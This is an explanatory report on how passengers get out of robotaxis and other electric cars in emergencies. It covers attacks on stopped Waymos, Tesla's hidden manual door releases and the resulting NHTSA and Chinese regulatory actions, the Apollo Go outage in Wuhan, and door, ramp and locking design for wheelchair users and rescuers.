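Waymo called the attack a "rare occurrence", but others have been reported. On 9 May 2026, one of two men grabbed a Waymo's bumper at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco, and the car did not move while they smashed its windows and climbed on it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* reports that support staff declined to move the car when the passenger, Sherman Watson, asked them to. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life. Gazetteer SF described a man who tried the door handle of a Waymo waiting at a traffic light, then waved a knife at the rider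 and walked away.

Some passengers who have been through this still don't want a driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, an author who writes about technology, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five men on e-bikes forced it to stop, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They left after about five minutes. He said he had felt safe, because the cameras were recording the men and a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. When two men in front of her Waymo harassed Amina Green, a technologist, she felt "like a sitting duck", but she still preferred the Waymo to a car with a driver.

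Waymo's caution is reasonable, because staff watching through cameras may miss somebody crouching beside a wheel, and letting staff drive towards people would sooner or later injure a bystander. But the rule has no exception for an attack, so anyone who knows about it can trap a car's passengers. Locked doors also protect passengers less than Waymo told Fulop they did, since Watson's attackers broke the windows.

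A narrower exception could help without letting the car push through people. When a passenger reports an attack and staff confirm it on the cameras, the car could accept a smaller gap than usual and leave at walking pace by any clear route, including in reverse. At 3 mph, it has one-hundredth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and people have time to step back, although it could still crush a foot. Fulop's attacker kept moving from one window to another, so the car may have had a clear route at some point during the six minutes. In Watson's case, the car could not have left safely while a man was holding its bumper, but it could have sounded its horn and announced over a loudspeaker that it was recording and that the police were coming.

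The possibility of an attack also affects the design of stop controls. A terrified passenger may press the nearest button. If that triggers an emergency stop that only a staff review can end, the car will stay there after the attacker has stepped aside, so staff need to be able to release it within seconds. An external stop command for firefighters would need an identity check, or attackers could use it to hold a car more easily than by grabbing its bumper. The Cybercab's emergency stop is particularly unsuitable when the threat is outside, because the passenger triggers it by pulling the lever that opens the door.

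## Getting out once the car has stopped

A passenger who has stopped the car still has to open a door and find somewhere safe to stand. But a door that always opens easily is unsafe, because doors have to stay shut in a crash, in fast traffic or when somebody outside is trying to get in.

### How an electric latch works

A car door stays shut because a rotating hook inside it closes around a metal loop on the door frame. A small catch called a pawl drops into a notch in the hook and stops it from turning back. To open the door, something has to lift the pawl. In an older car, pulling the handle lifts it through a cable or rod. In a car with an electric latch, the passenger presses a button, a computer checks whether the door may open, and a small motor lifts the pawl.

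That check is useful while the car is moving, because the computer can ignore the button until the car has stopped. But the door's motor usually runs on a low-voltage supply of about 12 volts, not the large battery that drives the wheels. An electric car can therefore have plenty of charge for driving but no power to open its doors. A crash or fire can also cut the low-voltage wiring.

When the power fails, a spring keeps the pawl in its notch and the door stays shut. This protects people during a crash, when they could fall out of an open door, but not once the car has stopped and is filling with smoke. The passenger then needs the manual door release, which lifts the pawl without power.

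Many family cars also have a child lock, a switch on the edge of each rear door that disables the inside handle. A company that turns such cars into robotaxis has to make sure these locks stay off, since most of its passengers sit in the back.

### A release the driver did not know about

The owner of a 2022 Tesla Model 3 told NHTSA that a head-on collision in Georgia had cut the car's power. The electric door releases stopped working and the interior caught fire. He climbed into the back and broke a rear window with his legs. He had a broken hip and arm, and later needed a hip replacement. *Big Changes Are Coming to Electric Vehicle Door Handles* quotes his complaint, in which he wrote that he had not known where the manual release was.

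The mechanical release was on the door beside the driver, just in front of the window switches. NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026) describes it as a lever that the driver pulls up. The owner's manual shows it with a blue arrow, but the lever in the picture has no label. The driver went to the back seat next, but the 2022 Model 3 has no mechanical release for its rear doors.

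This man owned the car and could easily reach the lever. A robotaxi passenger may be riding in that model for the first time and has had no reason to read its manual.

In November 2025 he petitioned NHTSA to investigate the release as a defect in about 179,000 cars. The agency denied the petition on 22 July 2026. It had found one complaint, his own, which involved one injury and no deaths. It also found that FMVSS No. 206, the federal standard for door locks and latches, has no requirements for the location or labelling of a manual release. The standard is mainly about keeping doors shut so that a crash does not throw people out.

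NHTSA acknowledged that a hidden release could stop someone from escaping a fire. On the same day, it disclosed that it had granted a separate petition for a new standard, which would require "a robust and obvious door egress system" in all motor vehicles. Digital Trends' *Tesla’s hidden door problem might end up fixing every car in America* suggests that the agency rejected the defect petition because it was already investigating Tesla's doors. In its official notice, however, NHTSA said that further investigation was unlikely to find a safety defect and that a new rule would deal with the problem better.

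A rule is the better remedy, since other makers also use electric latches. But one complaint is a poor measure of how hard the lever is to find, because most owners never need it and people who die looking for it cannot report the problem. NHTSA could learn more by timing people unfamiliar with the car as they try to get out while it is parked with its power off.

Kovac (2026) reports in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* that any new standard could be years away. Stumpf adds in *Tesla’s Controversial Door Handles Could Trigger New Safety Rules* that NHTSA considers rulemaking its slowest regulatory tool. New standards also usually apply only to future vehicles, so the robotaxis already on the road would probably not change.

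### Doors that nobody could open from outside

NHTSA's other main inquiry into Tesla's doors concerns people who cannot let themselves out. The agency opened it on 15 September 2025, and it covers an estimated 174,290 Model Ys from the 2021 model year. *Electronic door handles become inoperative* (NHTSA, 2025) describes nine reports of doors that would not open from outside. Four people broke a window to get in. In the most common cases, a parent had just put a child in the back seat, or had got out to take one from it, and then could not open any door.

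The latches seem to have had too little voltage. Repair invoices showed that mechanics had replaced the low-voltage battery afterwards, but none of the owners reported seeing a warning beforehand. Tesla's manual explains how to restore power from outside by connecting a separate 12-volt source to two points on the car, but a parent in a car park is unlikely to have such a source. The investigation focuses on the outside handles because they have no mechanical backup.

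By 27 October the agency had 16 reports, about one for every 11,000 cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025) asked Tesla how it intended rescuers to remove people from a car with low voltage. It also asked for any studies of how people use the doors, and told Tesla to state plainly if it had none. Tesla's answer was due on 10 December 2025. In late July 2026, Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way.

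Robotaxis often carry people in the same position as those children. A sleeping or unconscious passenger cannot work an inside release, however well it is marked, so a firefighter has to be able to open the door from outside.

There is no official count of people who have died because they could not open a Tesla's doors. Neither NHTSA inquiry lists any reported deaths. The SAFE Exit Act, a bill that has not passed Congress, cites 15 deaths linked to hard-to-find manual releases, but that figure is not the finding of an investigation. Bloomberg has also reported a pattern of people being unable to leave Teslas after a crash, with fatal results in some cases. The cause of such a death is hard to establish because investigators have to work out whether the person survived the impact and would have got out if the door had opened.

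Chinese state media reported in October 2025 that the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had died after a crash and fire because passers-by could not open the doors from outside, according to The Straits Times' *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China* (2026).

### China's recall and its new handle rules

On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other makers announced that they would recall about 4.3 million cars in China because their emergency releases might be hard to find or use after a crash. Tesla accounted for 2,975,910 of them. Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026) reports that the regulator objected partly because the handles were too close in colour to the trim around them.

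Tesla's remedy is a warning label and a software update that lowers the windows automatically after a collision. Neither changes the door mechanism, according to International Business Times' *Tesla Recalls Nearly 3 Million Cars in China Over Hidden Door Handles*.

The label is cheap and would probably have helped the driver in Georgia. It will be less useful to someone who is blind or surrounded by smoke, unless they can also feel it. The window update gives people a second way out, but the motors have to lower the glass before the power fails. A fire that starts without a collision, like the one in the hypothetical smoke-filled robotaxi, may not trigger the windows to open.

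China has also written a standard for new cars, GB 48001-2026. Regulators approved it on 28 January 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Monika, 2026, *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles*). Every door except the tailgate must have an outside handle that can unlock it mechanically, with enough room for a hand. The handle must work after an accident or an electrical failure, according to All About Industries' *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*. Inside, the mechanical release must be visible and clear of other parts (Michigan Public, 2026). That would rule out some existing Tesla designs, in which a rear passenger has to remove a speaker cover and pull a cable.

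Reports differ on when makers must comply. Some give 2027 for new models, while China Daily's *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for newly approved models and 1 January 2029 for models already approved.

The Chinese rules deal with both passengers who cannot find the release and rescuers who have no handle to pull. They don't require anyone to test whether a frightened passenger who doesn't know the car can find the release, even though a visible handle may not be obvious.

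### How robotaxi doors open

Tesla's converted Model Ys may have the worst doors for passengers if the car loses power. According to International Business Times, someone in the back of a Model Y has to remove a cover in the door pocket and pull a concealed cable. The cable is within reach, but a passenger is unlikely to find it by feeling around in the dark. Unless Tesla has changed the doors in its taxi fleet, the passengers who depend on the cable will be unfamiliar with the car.

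The Cybercab is much better in this respect because its manual release is the second stage of the ordinary door lever. A frightened person whose first pull fails will probably pull harder, which operates the release. But the door is heavy, and a frail passenger might release the latch and still be unable to lift the door without power.

Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguar I-Paces, which have ordinary inside handles that work the latch mechanically. Passengers already know how to use these handles. In many cars, though, the first pull on a locked door only unlocks it and the second opens it, so a passenger who pulls only once may think the door has jammed.

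Zoox's van and Waymo's Ojai have powered sliding doors. A sliding door cannot swing into the path of a cyclist, and the Zoox has doors on both sides, so its passengers can usually get out on the side away from traffic. But a powered sliding door is harder to open by hand after an electrical failure. The release has to free the door from its motor as well as its latch, and the passenger then has to push the door along its track, which may be uphill if the car has stopped on a slope.

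### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The doors worked when more than 100 Apollo Go cars broke down in Wuhan, but many passengers could not leave safely. Police began receiving calls about stopped cars around 9 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reproduces the account of a passenger whose car began to stutter soon after setting off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message telling him to stay inside with his belt fastened and expect staff in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the SOS button on the ceiling. An agent answered in about ten seconds, blamed a network fault, said staff were on their way, offered him a refund and let him get out. He opened the door by pressing its button and walked away.

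Others were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, an elevated road with no traffic lights. A traffic police officer confirmed in a video that the doors could open but said some passengers had called the police because of the heavy traffic, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

Their fear was reasonable. Suppose a passenger has to cross one 12-foot lane to reach the edge of the road. At a normal walking pace of 4 feet per second, that takes three seconds, during which a car at 50 mph travels 220 feet. Someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs a gap of about 350 feet, and has to judge it at night from behind a stationary car. An elevated road may have no footpath at its edge.

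Staying in the car was also dangerous. Police reported no injuries, but 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* mentions rear-end collisions. Staff on the emergency line could have helped passengers decide whether to get out, by looking through the car's cameras for a gap in traffic or arranging for police to close a lane, but some passengers could not get through. City News Service found that when a reporter called Apollo Go's ordinary customer service, the agent did not know of any widespread fault.

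The only official explanation so far is the police's preliminary one, a "system malfunction". The city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of an investigation, but by early September Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), attributes the stops to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, but gives no source. This explanation fits the agent's remark about a network fault, but the passenger's SOS call got through, so his car cannot have lost every connection.

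If the commentary is right, a single fault could have both stopped the cars and weakened the help line their passengers then needed. The same article describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require an automated driving system (ADS) to handle a lost connection without remote assistance. That could keep cars from stopping in the middle lane, provided their sensors and steering still work well enough to get them to the edge of the road.

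Alvarez (2026) reported in April, in *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*, that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles after the shutdown. Apollo Go resumed a limited service in outlying parts of Wuhan in August. According to Fortune (2026), the closest parallel is probably the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which stalled much of Waymo's fleet. There too, whether passengers could get out safely depended on where the car had stopped.

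### A burning taxi with jammed doors

The virtual-reality study for Britain's Department for Transport included a scene in which a taxi caught fire and stopped with its doors shut. The researchers used participants' comments and their own suggestions to describe what passengers would need in that situation. They chose the jammed door in advance, so the scene is not evidence that such failures are common.

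Before the car stops, passengers would need an alarm they could see and hear, and ventilation to clear some of the smoke. Once it stops, the doors should unlock or open automatically, with a manual override in case they do not. Lights, contrasting colours and raised marks would help people find the handles. If the doors still failed, passengers would need a tool for breaking a window and instructions for using it. Jess, who has impaired vision, suggested showing passengers a safety video before they board.

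Windows are a poor substitute for doors when passengers need to get out. Natalie, who was six months pregnant, said she would not want to jump out even if she could break the glass. In the collision scene, Noel, who was 61, doubted that he could easily climb out of a rear window. The analysis includes proposals for glass that breaks more easily for people with weak arms, and even for a removable roof panel. Weaker glass would be easier for passengers to break, but it wouldn't help them climb out, and it would also make it easier for an attacker to break in. Climbing through a roof would be even harder for Natalie and Noel. Carmakers would do better to spend the money on a second, independent way to open the doors.

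Passengers also have to get clear of the car. The analysis gives "at least 50 metres" (164 feet) as an example of what the car might tell them. Walking that far takes about 40 seconds at a normal pace and more than a minute for a slow walker, far longer than an emergency stop from 30 mph. A car that chooses where to stop should therefore account for where passengers can walk, and a gap between parked cars and a wall may be worse than the open street.

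### What a handle cannot do for a wheelchair user

Nicola, a participant with a physical impairment, asked whether the ramp in the fire scene could still fold out if the doors opened but "the electrics have gone". Without the ramp, a passenger who cannot leave their wheelchair would face a drop to the road.

Before using the ramp, the passenger has to be free of the straps or clamps that hold the chair to the floor. These are often behind the chair and close to the ground, where the passenger cannot reach them. In a taxi, the driver undoes them. A driverless car would need a single release within the passenger's reach that frees the whole chair and works without power.

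The ramp then needs room. If the car's floor is 12 inches above the road and the ramp rises one foot for every six feet along the ground, the ramp extends six feet from the side of the car. A wheelchair four feet long needs another four feet at the bottom. If the car is 6.5 feet wide and has stopped in the middle of a 12-foot lane, the passenger will roll more than seven feet into the next lane before the chair is clear of the ramp. If the car had stopped at the kerb, the passenger could roll onto the pavement down a shorter, less steep ramp.

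Where the car stops matters more to a wheelchair user than to other passengers. An emergency stop in the traffic lane may leave them no safer unless somebody stops the traffic. If a passenger has booked a wheelchair space, the automated driving system (ADS) should give more weight to reaching a kerb, although a fire may leave no time to get there.

A ramp that unfolds by hand would solve Nicola's electrical problem for someone with a helper. A passenger travelling alone would need a ramp that opens under its own weight or with a spring. Some people could not roll themselves down even that ramp. Remote staff cannot push a wheelchair, so a company that carries these passengers without a driver needs a way to get a trained person to the car quickly.

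### When a door should stay shut

There are good reasons to keep doors shut after a stop. A passenger may step in front of a lorry or swing the door into a cyclist. A child, a drunk passenger or someone with dementia may wander into traffic. After a collision or an attack, some people will feel safer inside. In the British study's collision scene, Naledi worried that the other driver might come over and blame her. The analysis recommended letting passengers like her lock the doors and letting those who wanted to leave release them.

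Much of this conflict disappears if the inside and outside handles follow different rules, as they do in most ordinary cars. Locking only the outside handle keeps an attacker out while still letting the passenger leave. Once the car has stopped, the inside release should always open the door, because the passenger may know about a fire or a threat that neither the ADS nor the staff can see. A passenger can still look before stepping out if the door opens when it should have stayed shut, but may have no chance of escaping a fire if it won't open.

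The car can still discourage a dangerous exit. When somebody touches the handle, the car could announce "Traffic on your left, use the right-hand door" and light up the safer side. It could also delay the electric latch for a second or two while a cyclist passes, as long as a full pull on the mechanical release overrides the delay. A young child travelling alone is the hardest case, since they may ignore the warning. But locking them in relies on an adult arriving before a fire spreads, and no company has shown that it can guarantee this.

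At 65 mph, falling out of the car is likely to be worse than staying in a smoky cabin for the few seconds it takes to stop. A maker could use a small electromagnet to block the manual release whenever the wheels are turning, with a spring that removes the block if the power fails. But if a faulty speed sensor registered a parked car as moving, the block would trap everyone inside. The Cybercab avoids that failure by letting a full pull open the door at any speed, though a passenger might then fall out while the car is moving.

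It is harder to decide when the outside handles should work, because rescuers need to open the same door that an attacker is trying to force. The car could unlock them automatically after a serious crash or when a detector finds smoke, if it did so before the power failed. If a rider collapses when there has been no crash or smoke, staff could unlock the doors after a firefighter phones them. Once the doors are unlocked, a mechanical handle like the one China will require would let the rescuer in even if the power then failed.

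Lowering the windows automatically carries more risk. If a slight bump could trigger it, a group surrounding a robotaxi could open its windows by hitting it with another car. An obvious inside lever has a similar weakness, since an attacker who breaks the window can reach in and pull it. Placing the lever low on the door would make that harder, but the passenger would still need to find it in the dark.
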